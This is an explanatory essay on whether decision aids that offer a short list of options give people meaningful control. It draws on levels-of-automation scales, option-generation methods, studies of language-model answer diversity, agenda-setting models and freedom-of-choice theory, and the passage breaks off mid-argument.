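# Choosing from a machine's list: whether decision aids that offer several options leave people in meaningful control

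## What is a system that offers options, and what would it mean to control the decision?

A decision aid is a computer system that helps a person work out what to do. Many decision aids give a single recommendation, while others produce several solutions to the same problem and ask the person to pick one. For example, a navigation app shows a driver three routes, and planning software can show a military commander several candidate plans. The practice of offering several solutions rests on the assumption that the person controls the decision because they make the final choice.

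Suppose a crew is descending towards a pole of the Moon. The light is poor and shadows cover the craters and boulders, so the commander cannot judge the ground by eye. A laser scanner maps the terrain, and onboard software searches the map for landing sites. It marks three on the display. Site A has the smoothest ground, site B is closest to the rocks the crew came to study, and site C needs the least fuel. The commander has perhaps ten seconds to choose. She touches B, and the autopilot flies the craft there. This scene is invented, but Chua (2013) worked with NASA's Astronaut Office on how to divide the same task between crew and software, in *System Design Considerations for Human-Automation Function Allocation During Lunar Landing*. Chua judged the landings by much the same criteria (the quality of the site, its distance from the point of interest, and the fuel used).

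The commander clearly made a choice, but it is less clear that she controlled where the craft landed. Suppose the software considered five thousand sites and rejected most of them because the ground was steeper than a limit engineers had set years earlier. Suppose also that a ridge hid a level shelf from the scanner, and that the commander remembers this shelf from photographs. She would have preferred to land there, but the shelf is not one of the three circles on the display, and she has no way to enter it. Did she decide where to land, or only which of three permitted sites to use? The general question is whether choosing from a machine's list gives a person meaningful control over the decision and, if not, what is missing.

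### The steps of a decision

The choice comes late in a decision. Before the commander touches the screen, people or machines have defined the problem, generated options, discarded most of them and arranged the rest. The table divides the decision into seven steps and shows who or what performs each one in the lander.

| Step | What it involves | In the lander |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Settling what the problem is and what counts as a good answer | Engineers and mission planners, before launch |
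| Generating | Producing candidate answers | Software, from the scanned terrain |
| Filtering | Discarding candidates that break some limit | Software, using the slope limit |
| Ranking | Putting the remaining candidates in order | Software, using a score |
| Presenting | Choosing how many to show, and with what information | Software, to a design fixed in advance |
| Selecting | Picking one | The commander |
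| Carrying out | Acting on the pick | The autopilot |

The *option generator* is the part of the system that generates, filters and ranks options. The *option set* is the three sites on the display. The commander's *decision space* is everything she could do, whether or not the display shows it, including landing on the hidden shelf and climbing back to orbit.

The commander performs one of the seven steps, but how much each step matters varies from case to case, so her share of the control isn't necessarily one seventh. If the three sites differ a great deal and the discarded ones were all hopeless, selecting may matter more than everything before it. The division of labour also varies between systems. A traveller who tells a booking program that she wants to arrive by noon and avoid changing trains has done some of the framing and filtering herself.

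The steps can also overlap, and the finished list doesn't show where a candidate dropped out. The shelf might be absent because the scanner didn't detect it, because it failed the slope limit, or because it ranked fourth and the display shows only the top three. The commander sees the same three circles in each case, although the first problem calls for a better sensor, the second for a different limit, and the third for a longer list.

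### Ladders of automation

Engineers were dividing up decisions in this way long before present-day AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and of their sensors and mechanical arms. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they put forward a graded scale to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. Scales of this kind, which rank systems by how much of a task the machine does, go by the name of *levels of automation*. The best-known wording of the 1978 ladder comes from a later restatement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which Chua reproduces. In paraphrase it runs:

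1. The computer gives no help, and the person takes every decision and action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. The computer suggests one alternative.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
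8. The computer informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

On rung 2 the machine offers every option, on rung 3 a few, and on rung 4 only one. The distinction is useful, but it needs two qualifications. Offering every option makes sense where rules fix the alternatives, as in chess, where White has twenty legal first moves. But no program could list every treatment for a patient or every plan for a battle, so in most serious decisions a set of options is "complete" only relative to the method used to generate it. The ladder also ranks a single suggestion as more automated than a short list, yet a doctor who receives one suggestion and may ignore it has more freedom than a doctor who must pick from three. The ladder does not capture this difference because none of these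 rungs specifies whether the person may choose something that isn't on the list.

The lander is hard to place on the ladder. It narrows the sites to a few, which belongs on rung 3, but it also flies the craft to the chosen site, and rung 3 does not specify who flies. A single ladder has to combine several jobs that a designer can assign separately.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, pulled those jobs apart. They distinguished four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Their ten levels, which they went on to try out with thirty people in a simulated control task, assign each function to the person, the computer or both:

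| Level | Who monitors | Who generates options | Who selects | Who implements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
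| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Level 7, the *rigid system*, is the commander's position. It is the only level at which the computer alone generates the options and the person alone selects, and the person may pick only from the computer's limited set. Level 5, decision support, has the same arrangement for monitoring, selecting and implementing, but the person can help to generate options. Most of the dispute about machine-made lists is about that difference. Endsley and Kaber placed the rigid system above level 6, where the person and the computer share both generating and selecting. Their ordering therefore puts a person who makes the final choice alone but can't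 generate options further from manual control than a person who shares both jobs.

Chua also sets out a scale that NASA developed for spacecraft. Unlike Endsley and Kaber's table, it covers what the person learns about the ranking. In the part of the scale that deals with deciding, the computer performs the final ranking at levels 5 to 8. At levels 5 and 6, the person sees the logic behind the ranking. At level 7, the person sees a reduced set of options without that logic, and at level 8, the person sees nothing. Two landers could therefore show the same three circles but sit at different levels, because only one also displays why site A ranked above site B.

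Critics object that all these scales reduce too much to a single dimension. Chua, following the engineer Amy Pritchett and her colleagues, argues that levels give a one-sided account centred on the machine, and that two systems at the same level may work very differently. Shneiderman (2020) goes further and treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for a high degree of both. If he is right, neither the power of the option generator nor the fact that a person makes the selection is enough to show whether that person has control.

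### Forced choice and open choice

The difference between Endsley and Kaber's levels 5 and 7 needs a name of its own. In a *forced choice* the person must pick from the option set and can neither refuse nor add to it. In an *open choice* the person sees the option set but may also decide outside it. (Some experimenters call these the strict and the lenient version.)

A driver whose phone shows three routes has an open choice, because she can take one of them or turn down a lane that the app never listed. A passenger in a driverless taxi has a forced choice if the taxi cannot enter a closed street and its screen shows three places to get out, requires her to tap one and accepts no other address. The software might be identical in both cases, but only the driver can do something that isn't on the list.

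Real arrangements can be less clear-cut. A lander might let its commander reject all three sites and abort to orbit, but not let her name a fourth site. Her choice is open because the abort lies outside the option set, but it is her only alternative to the listed sites, and taking it means giving up the mission. The two terms describe what an arrangement permits, which may differ from what people do under it. A driver in a strange city at night may be free to take any street but never think of one that isn't on the phone's suggested routes.

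### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons. Wood (2026) traces it to Richard Moyes of the campaigning organisation Article 36. In 2013 Moyes called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. He wanted efforts at a ban to centre on a "robust definition of meaningful human control over individual attacks".

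Moyes and Article 36 gave little definition of the phrase. Five years later, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that policy-makers and engineers still had no detailed theory of what it meant, and they proposed two conditions of their own, tracking and tracing. The phrase spread anyway, perhaps helped by its vagueness, and Wood recounts that writers on medicine, driverless vehicles and AI in general took it up. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has meanwhile moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood regards as a further version of the same idea. He thinks the group probably changed the wording because some states had come to find the older phrase too political.

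The word "meaningful" is there because a person's presence is little evidence of control. People in this field describe a person as "in the loop" when the person takes a direct part in the system's decision, and "on the loop" when the system runs by itself but the person can override it. Wood points out that an operator may have to press a button before a weapon fires and still not understand the situation or the machine well enough to have real control. A system that waits for someone to pick from a list always has a person in the loop, so checking for one, the crudest test of human control, is useless for judging such a system.

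More detailed tests exist, but they were not written for systems that offer a list of options. The US Department of Defense, in the policy that Wood cites, asks among other things that an autonomous weapon be easy for trained operators to understand, give transparent feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The lander could meet all of these requirements and still show only three sites, with no way to choose a fourth.

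Wood thinks that many accounts of meaningful human control are wrong to require a person to supervise at the moment of action. In his example, someone who sets a thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls the temperature of the office, although the device does all the later adjusting. On this view, people can exercise control through the limits they set beforehand. Applied to the lander, the argument awkwardly gives a good deal of control to whoever fixed the slope limit and the scoring rule. The commander has control only so far as she helped set them or knowingly accepted them when she used the system.

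### A say, an influence and a responsibility

Some of the disagreement about control comes from confusing three things the commander might have. She might have a *formal say*, meaning the procedure requires her choice before the craft goes anywhere. She might have *causal influence*, which depends on whether, and how much, a different choice would have changed the outcome. And she might bear *responsibility*, meaning she is the one who must answer for the landing if it goes wrong.

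A person can have formal say over a decision without much influence on its outcome, or the reverse. If sites A, B and C lie fifty metres from one another on the same plain, the commander keeps her full formal say, but her choice has almost no influence on how the mission turns out. The engineer who set the slope limit has no say during the descent, but if he had set it two degrees higher, she might have been offered three other sites.

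Responsibility can be separated from both, as observers of automation noticed early. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Chua mentions a sharper form of the problem, the "responsibility-authority double bind", in which the automation has sole authority over an action and the human is responsible for it. A forced choice differs slightly because the person has some authority over the last step. How much that authority matters depends on which options the system lists. An organisation can give someone a formal say, and the blame that goes with it, by writing a line in a manual, but that line cannot give her influence if her three options all lead to much the same outcome.

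## How does a system turn many possible actions into a short list?

Suppose a chemical plant upwind of a care home is leaking, and the manager has to move forty residents. A planning program finds eight plans that would get everyone out. The numbers in this fictional case are small enough to check by hand.

| Route | Minutes | Residents separated from their carers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 40 | 12 |
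| Bridge | 41 | 12 |
| Bridge | 42 | 11 |
| River road | 47 | 0 |
| River road | 49 | 3 |
| Hill road | 55 | 0 |
| Hill road | 62 | 0 |
| Hill road | 75 | 0 |

The manager's screen has room for three plans. Which three appear depends on a series of design decisions, most of them made long before the leak.

### From possible actions to a list

An option generator can produce only options that its model can represent. This program describes a plan by the road the vehicles take and the vehicle each resident rides in. With three roads, four vehicles and forty residents, there are more than 10²⁴ combinations. The manager could also keep everyone indoors with the windows shut, but the program can't list that option because every plan it represents puts residents in vehicles.

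Constraints, such as the number of seats in a minibus or the weight a bridge can carry, then rule out most of the candidates. The system removes a plan that breaks a time limit by a minute just as it removes one that breaks it by an hour. A limit of 60 minutes would remove the two slowest plans in the table, and a limit of 45 minutes would remove every plan except the bridge. A rule that no resident may travel without a carer would leave the plans of 47, 55, 62 and 75 minutes, and the manager would never learn that a faster evacuation was possible.

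The *objective* is the formula that scores the remaining candidates. If it counts only minutes, the 40-minute plan comes first, although it separates twelve residents from their carers. If the designer adds one minute to the score for each separated resident, the 47-minute plan comes first with a score of 47, and the 40-minute and 49-minute plans tie for second with 52. The 40-minute plan beats the 47-minute plan only if the penalty is less than 35 seconds per separated resident. The manager may not know that this penalty exists, even if they have strong views about how large it should be.

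Next, the system cuts the list to a set length, which in some programs the user chooses. The optimisation program LINGO, for example, has a setting for the number of solutions. The *k best solutions example* from LINDO, its maker, illustrates the setting with a shopper filling a picnic basket. The basket that best pleases a friend contains none of the shopper's own favourites, so the shopper asks for the four best baskets, hoping that one will suit them both.

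A cut can also fall in the middle of a tie. Biologists use the program Capybara to compare the evolutionary trees of hosts and parasites. Its help page *Suboptimal enumeration* gives an example with 40 solutions tied for best and 396 tied for second best. A user who asks for 100 gets all 40 of the best and an arbitrary 60 of the rest, so 336 solutions are left out although they rank equally with those 60. It also matters whether a program cuts or filters first. A solution is acyclic, roughly, if its events can be put into a consistent order in time. None of the 40 best solutions is acyclic, but 146 of the 396 are. A program that kept only the top 40 and then removed those that aren't acyclic would have none left to show.

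Finally, the interface arranges the remaining options. The manager's list begins with the bridge if it is sorted by time, and with the river road if it is sorted by separations. Some interfaces also grey out options, showing them but not letting the person select them. This restricts the choice as much as deleting them would, but it lets the person see what was excluded and question it. For example, if the hill road appears in grey with the note "too steep for the minibus", a manager who drove the minibus up there last winter knows that the program is wrong.

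### The best few by one score

The simplest way to produce several options is to take the *k* best, meaning the *k* highest-scoring plans, where *k* is the number wanted. A program can do this without listing every candidate. It can find the best plan, group the others by where they first depart from it, find the best plan in each group, and take the best of those as the runner-up. Repeating the procedure gives the third-best plan, the fourth-best and so on.

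If the system scores plans only by time, the three best take 40, 41 and 42 minutes. All three cross the same bridge and differ only in who sits where, so if a lorry blocks the bridge, all of the manager's options fail. This is common because small changes to a good plan usually change its score only slightly. Moving a resident to another vehicle might add a minute, while changing the road adds at least seven. A large problem has thousands of these small variations, and they can fill a list of any readable length before a real alternative appears. Options that differ in detail but share what matters are called *near-duplicates*.

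A list of the *k* best plans tends to leave out slightly worse but clearly different plans, which a person would often want as a second option.

### Requiring the options to differ

A direct remedy is to require a minimum distance between options. The designer chooses a measure of how far apart two solutions are, and the program finds the best solution, then the best one at least the required distance away. In the late 1990s, Althöfer and Wenzel studied the case of two options in *Two-best solutions under distance constraints*. They worked with matroids, a family of mathematical structures that includes the ways of linking a set of towns without any loops. Wappler (2002) built on work of this kind in *k-best solutions under Distance Constraints in Graphs*.

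If two plans count as different only when they use different roads, the manager's list becomes 40, 47 and 55 minutes, the fastest plan on each road. If the designer instead measures the distance between plans in minutes and requires a gap of at least two, the list becomes 40, 42 and 47, and two of the three plans again cross the same bridge. A distance rule guarantees only the kind of difference it measures. A measure based on roads would also treat two bridge plans as duplicates even if they put different residents on the bus without a carer, a difference that would matter to those residents' families.

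*Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, uses Abdelwahed's more general definition. The program receives a cost limit *c*, a maximum number of plans *k*, and a function λ that scores the diversity of any set of plans. It has to find a set of at most *k* plans, each costing no more than *c*, that either maximizes λ or brings it up to a required level.

In the care home, let *c* be 60 minutes, *k* be three, and λ be the number of different roads on the list. Six lists reach the maximum of three roads, including the list of 40, 47 and 55 minutes and the slower list of 42, 49 and 55. The definition doesn't rank the faster lists higher, because every plan within the limit counts as good enough. If the designer lowers *c* to 50 minutes, the hill road can't appear on any list.

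Finding the most varied set can also take a very long time. Häcker, Bouros and colleagues (2021), in *Most Diverse Near-Shortest Paths*, looked for routes that stay within a length limit and differ as much as possible. Their exact algorithm goes through every route within the limit and forms every possible group of *k* routes. Eight routes make 56 groups of three, but a thousand make more than 166 million, so the researchers also designed three faster methods that give up some diversity. Fomin, Golovach and colleagues, in *Diverse collections in matroids and graphs*, proved that if P does not equal NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm for three related problems is fast on every input. Their own algorithms remain workable when the number of solutions and the required difference are small. For large problems, the list on the screen may therefore be less varied than it could be, and the person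 looking at it can't tell.

Land and water planners had another reason to want variety. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill and colleagues (1982) pointed out that a mathematical model never contains everything that matters in a public plan. Some concerns are qualitative, some are unknown, and decision-makers keep some to themselves. Many solutions may score almost the same on the modelled goals but involve drastically different actions, and one of them may be much better on a goal that nobody modelled. Brill and colleagues therefore wanted models to produce a few solutions that all perform well but differ greatly from one another.

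Their method has the name Hop, Skip, and Jump. It starts with a good solution and records which decision variables are above zero in it, in other words, what the plan actually does. The planner sets a target for each goal, for example a cost no more than a fifth above the lowest possible. Among all the solutions that meet the targets, the program then looks for the one that does least of what is on the record:

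minimise the sum of *xᵢ* over all *i* in *K*, subject to *fⱼ(x)* ≥ *Tⱼ* for every goal *j*

Here *K* is the record, *xᵢ* is the amount of activity *i* in the plan, *fⱼ* is the score on goal *j*, and *Tⱼ* is the target for that goal. The program adds the new solution's activities to the record and repeats the search. Brill and colleagues tried this on a land-use model from a regional planning commission and got alternatives that met the targets with very different land-use patterns. A year earlier, *Generating alternative solutions for dynamic programming models of water resources problems* (Hopkins, Brill and Wong, 1981) presented a technique with the same aim for problems that a computer solves stage by stage.

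This approach can help when a person knows something that the model leaves out. Suppose the care home's manager has watched the river rise all week, but the model contains no water levels. The bridge and the river road may both flood. With a target of 60 minutes, a search for plans unlike the earlier ones finds the hill road, and the manager can pick it without telling the program about the river. But this works only because the roads in the model happen to differ in their exposure to flooding, which the model doesn't include. Cao and Yeomans, who apply such methods to water management, write only that "it is hoped" that some of the dissimilar solutions will serve the unmodelled goals. The target matters too, since 50 minutes would have excluded the hill road before the search began.

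### Keeping two goals apart

A program can also score minutes and separations separately. It drops any plan if another plan is at least as good on both goals and better on one. It then shows the remaining plans, which are called the *Pareto front*.

In the table, the 40-minute plan stays because nothing is faster. The 41-minute plan drops out because it is slower and separates the same number of residents. The 42-minute plan stays because it separates eleven residents, fewer than the twelve separated by the faster plans. The 47-minute plan stays because it is the fastest that separates nobody, and all the slower plans drop out because they take longer and cannot improve on that. The front therefore consists of the 40-, 42- and 47-minute plans.

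This way, the designer doesn't have to decide in secret how much time avoiding a separation is worth. The list can also include compromises that a single score would never rank first. Let *w* be the number of minutes each separated resident adds to the score. The 42-minute plan beats the 40-minute plan only if *w* is above 2, and beats the 47-minute plan only if *w* is below 5/11. No value of *w* satisfies both, so a program that searched for the front by trying one weight after another would miss the 42-minute plan.

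But a Pareto front doesn't guarantee variety. Two of the three plans here cross the bridge, and the 55-minute hill road plan is missing because the 47-minute plan is faster and also keeps everyone with their carers. For a manager who fears a flood, every plan on the list depends on the river. Adding distance from the water as a third goal would bring back the hill road plan. With more goals, though, one plan less often matches or beats another on all of them, so the front grows and the designer needs another rule to shorten it.

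| Rule | Plans shown (minutes) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Three fastest | 40, 41, 42 | Every plan that avoids the bridge |
| Three best with a one-minute penalty per separation | 40, 47, 49 | The hill road |
| Fastest on each road | 40, 47, 55 | The 42-minute compromise |
| Pareto front on both goals | 40, 42, 47 | The hill road |

The program found the same eight plans in every row. A manager who wants a fast plan that keeps everyone together would probably choose the 47-minute one, but she would never see it under the first rule.

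### Several answers from a language model

Language models produce options differently. They write text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. A designer who wants three options can ask the same question three times.

Repeated sampling does not ensure that the answers differ. If a model gives the same idea four times in five, three separate draws will all contain it about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). An idea with a one-in-fifty chance of appearing in each draw will be in only about 6 per cent of such lists, however good it is.

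How much variety is left is now disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

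That comparison makes the answers look more alike than they are, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format whatever ideas they contain. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from the original experiment and found that pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but a good part of the reported similarity came from the shared question. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that nobody had measured how alike people's answers would be.

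Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, made that comparison using 390 prompts in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because no person was asked the same question fifty times. That gap is about 0.09, less than half the gap between a single model and different people. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the volunteers', but when all answers were cut to 500 characters, those from one model still shared more strings of letters than those from different people. All 23 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

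Counting the distinct options in a list is more useful than scoring their similarity, which doesn't show how many options a person actually has. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a measure of overall similarity made the gap between people and a model 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as measures that sorted ideas into categories. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. On average, ten answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o contained 2.88 distinct ones, and ten from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 1.76. These models are now old, and the program that sorted the answers agreed with human judges only 79 per cent of the time. But those limitations don't easily explain one example, in which five of GPT-4o's answers to the question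 of which car to buy in 2023 all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while eight people each named a different car.

Newer models still concentrate on a few ideas in at least one such task. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and the river comparison dates from antiquity, so the figure can't be generalised to the average request.

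Varied wording can hide the repetition. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined two small models' correct solutions to mathematics problems that had at least three workable approaches. Sixteen correct solutions contained about two distinct approaches on average. Further training that rewarded right answers made the models more accurate but reduced that average to between 1.5 and 1.9. Standard measures of diversity often missed this because they rated two rewordings of one approach as further apart than two different approaches. A care home that asked such a model for sixteen evacuation plans might get sixteen differently worded plans that all use the bridge.

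Designers can get more varied answers than they would by asking the same question again. Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, which brought three models roughly up to the variety of their human group. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) also reports more variety when a model writes several answers in one list, or one after another, than when it produces them separately, although the single list had the widest gap between its best and worst answers. Long lists eventually become repetitive or poor in quality. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) tries to avoid this by having the model list the alternatives for one decision at a time and picking among them at random. Rewording the request is less reliable. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried it, the answers spread out more on the similarity measures, but the number of distinct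 ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

A system can also use several generators. *Decision Support Systems with Multiple Choice Structure* (Althöfer, 2000) describes a setup in which two different chess programs each propose one move and a person must choose one of the two. Programs with different designs may disagree for interesting reasons. Language models from different companies offer some of the same benefit, since Davey and colleagues found more variety between models than within one, but the models are still more alike than different people are.

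### What no method can show

All of these methods choose from what the option generator can represent. A varied list may still contain a plan that serves a goal missing from the model, as the hill road did for the manager who feared a flood. But if the model lacks an action, no score, distance rule or front can put it on the list, and displaying every plan the program can represent wouldn't help either. The care home's program can't suggest closing the windows and staying put, although for a short leak that might be safer than any of the eight plans. Even a prediction set, a list built to contain the right answer at a stated rate, can include only answers its model has labels for.

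Language models are a partial exception because they don't work from a fixed set of options such as roads and seats. One might well propose staying indoors if the manager asked how to keep the residents safe, though asking for the best evacuation route would steer its answers towards roads. An engineer can at least read a route planner's list of variables and see that staying indoors isn't there. A language model has no such list, so neither the manager nor the engineer can look up which actions it would never have proposed.

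## Why might a choice among several options fall short of control?

Every list of options leaves something out, but an omission doesn't always reduce the chooser's control. If the lander's software discards a site on the wall of a crater, the commander loses no option she would have wanted. Critics of machine-made lists have to explain why some omissions do reduce control, and why the person's final choice doesn't make up for them.

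### Selecting the alternatives is itself a decision

Michael (2021), in *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution*, considers software that proposes several decisions and gives an argument for each. In his example, a civil servant has to decide how often a rubbish truck should visit a neighbourhood. She could keep the usual two collections a week because that is the default everywhere, increase them to three because the neighbourhood produces more rubbish than most, or cut them to one because residents are behind with their fees. The software neither favours an option nor acts on one, and the civil servant bears the responsibility. Michael still denies that she has full control. His argument runs roughly as follows:

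1. The alternatives she sees, and the arguments attached to them, affect what she decides.
2. The machine selects those alternatives and arguments without her.
3. Therefore the machine makes part of the decision, even if nobody interferes with her final choice.

The first premise is only sometimes true. If the civil servant would never cut a service because of unpaid fees, removing that option changes nothing. But the software might have given a better reason for a weekly collection, such as that half the houses stand empty in winter. Even if it listed every possible frequency, she might reject a good option because it came with a bad argument. The second premise is true while the software runs, although she could have helped to set it up. The argument shows that she lacks complete control, but not that she has little control.

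Michael responds by treating the person and the machine as a team and judging them by their joint performance rather than by who makes the decision. But a team can do excellent work while one member has almost no control over it. His call for explanations in both directions does more for control. The civil servant could then tell the software that unpaid fees are no reason to leave rubbish in the street, and the software could use her explanation in later proposals. She cannot do this with a list that only lets her tap one of three buttons.

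Michael also points out that a prediction can make itself true. If the truck comes three times a week because the software predicted more rubbish, residents may start throwing more away. The prediction then looks correct, and the civil servant can't tell from the result whether two collections would have been enough.

### Agenda power

*Agenda power* is influence over an outcome that comes from deciding which alternatives others may choose among. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled it for local referendums. An official proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a fallback that the official doesn't control. The official knows what the voters prefer and wants the largest budget that will pass.

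Suppose a shop owner orders stock through a supplier's program that is designed to favor large orders. She wants 50 crates, and each crate over or under 50 is equally bad for her. If she refuses the program's offer, she gets her standing order of 20 instead.

If she refuses, she ends up 30 crates short of the 50 she wants, so she would rather accept any offer between 20 and 80. The program can offer just under 80, and she will accept. (At exactly 80 she is indifferent, but 80 would pass in Romer and Rosenthal's model, which counts a tie as a vote in favour.) Nobody has deceived or forced her, but the order is almost 30 crates larger than she wanted. She could get 50 only by making her own proposal.

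According to this argument, someone who knows a person's preferences and controls her options can exploit her willingness to accept a poor offer. Her freedom to pick or refuse doesn't prevent this, so it isn't enough to give her control over the outcome.

A longer list would not necessarily help. If the program offered 79, 90 and 100 crates, she would still choose 79. Competition from a second supplier's program would help. If it offered 70, she would take that, and the first program would have to offer fewer than 70 to win her back, pushing the offers towards 50. Romer and Rosenthal likewise attribute the official's power to the absence of competing proposals.

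Now suppose that she can neither refuse nor add an option, and that the list contains only 90 and 100. She chooses 90, which is 40 crates from her ideal and worse for her than the standing order. The right to refuse would have protected her from any outcome more than 20 crates from her ideal, and the right to add an option would have let her order 50.

How much the right to refuse is worth depends on what happens after a refusal:

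| Standing order if she refuses | Largest order she will accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

For each crate removed from the standing order, the program can sell her one more. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a worthwhile new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. Voters can also be better off if an official may levy some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. The lander's commander is in a similarly weak position if her only alternative is to abort, because to save the mission she will accept a site far from the one she wanted.

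The model assumes an official who wants a large budget, but the argument also applies to software, which has no ambitions, if the program's objective differs from the person's own. If the program aimed to get as close as possible to 50 crates, its control of the list would do her no harm. The program also needs a rough estimate of where she would refuse, which might come from her past orders. Without that estimate it might offer 100, and she would turn it down. In a forced choice it needs no information about her, because she can't refuse.

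The 1978 paper presented a theory that Romer and Rosenthal had not yet tested. They were developing a test based on school districts in Oregon, where the amount a district could raise without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916. They expected districts with a low fallback to spend more, other things being equal. They also thought a controlled agenda had advantages, because it always produces a decision, which open majority voting may fail to do, and appears to limit the time and effort needed to decide. The shop owner benefits similarly, since she can place an order in seconds.

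### Why counting options doesn't measure freedom

Offering more options might seem an obvious way to give people more control. Economists have tried to work out when one set of options gives a person more freedom of choice than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three assumptions, or axioms, each of which looks reasonable:

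- **No choice:** any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- **Some choice:** a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom, or whether they are equal.

Together these axioms imply that freedom depends only on the number of options. A set containing only a train offers as much freedom as a set containing only a blue car, by the no-choice axiom. Independence then lets us add a red car to both, so a train and a red car offer as much freedom as a blue car and a red car. By swapping options one at a time, we can show that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. A larger set always offers more. A train and a bus offer more freedom than a train alone, and this remains true if we add a red car to both, so three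 options offer more freedom than two.

Pattanaik and Xu called this counting principle naive. Van Hees (2004) recounts in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they themselves illustrated its flaw with the cars and the train. A choice between a train and a car surely offers more than a choice between two colours of car, so they suspected that the independence axiom was at fault. The same problem arises when a machine lists near-duplicate options, such as three evacuation plans that use the same bridge.

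According to van Hees, the economist Amartya Sen raised a more fundamental objection, that the whole framework neglects preferences. Counting options ranks three medicines that would all make a patient ill above two that would cure her.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the problem to the no-choice axiom, which ranks all single-option sets equally. When he weakened the other two axioms, the only possible rankings were by number of options, by that number up to a fixed limit, or with all sets equal. He argues that if we know what a person wants, defenders of the no-choice axiom must explain why a set containing only a terrible option should rank equally with a set containing only an excellent one.

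Van Hees partly defends leaving preferences out. He thinks they matter to the *value* of a person's freedom but aren't needed to define freedom. On his view, the patient with three harmful medicines has some freedom of choice, but that freedom is worth little to her. The distinction makes little practical difference to her control over her treatment, since she can't obtain a cure either way.

One way to include preferences is to rank each set of options by its best one. On this ranking, removing other options does not reduce a person's freedom as long as her favourite stays on the list. This supports people who think that filtering is harmless, but it also implies, implausibly, that a machine that guessed her favourite correctly and displayed only that would leave her as free as before, although she would have nothing left to choose. Foster makes a similar point about Jill, a graduate who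 wants to be a civil engineer. Ranking by the best option treats a world in which engineering is her only possible career as equal to one in which she picks it from many.

Other options also matter when people don't yet know what they will want. In a ranking Foster describes, one set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. For example, the care home manager might get a list with the bridge plans of 40, 41 and 42 minutes, or one with the fastest plan on each road, at 40, 47 and 55 minutes. If she cares only about speed, the lists tie. If she wants to keep residents with their carers, the second list is better because its 47-minute plan separates nobody. If she learns that the river may flood, the second list is also better because it includes the hill road. The second list therefore offers more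 freedom, even though both have three options.

This ranking can't compare every pair of lists. A list of plans that take 47, 49 and 55 minutes is better than the three bridge plans for keeping people together but worse for speed, so neither list offers more freedom than the other.

Van Hees found that one way of measuring how varied the options are can lead to a contradiction. He tried to repair the independence axiom by giving a new option more credit the further it is from those already in the set. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, and that we measure the distance from a new option to the nearest one in the set.

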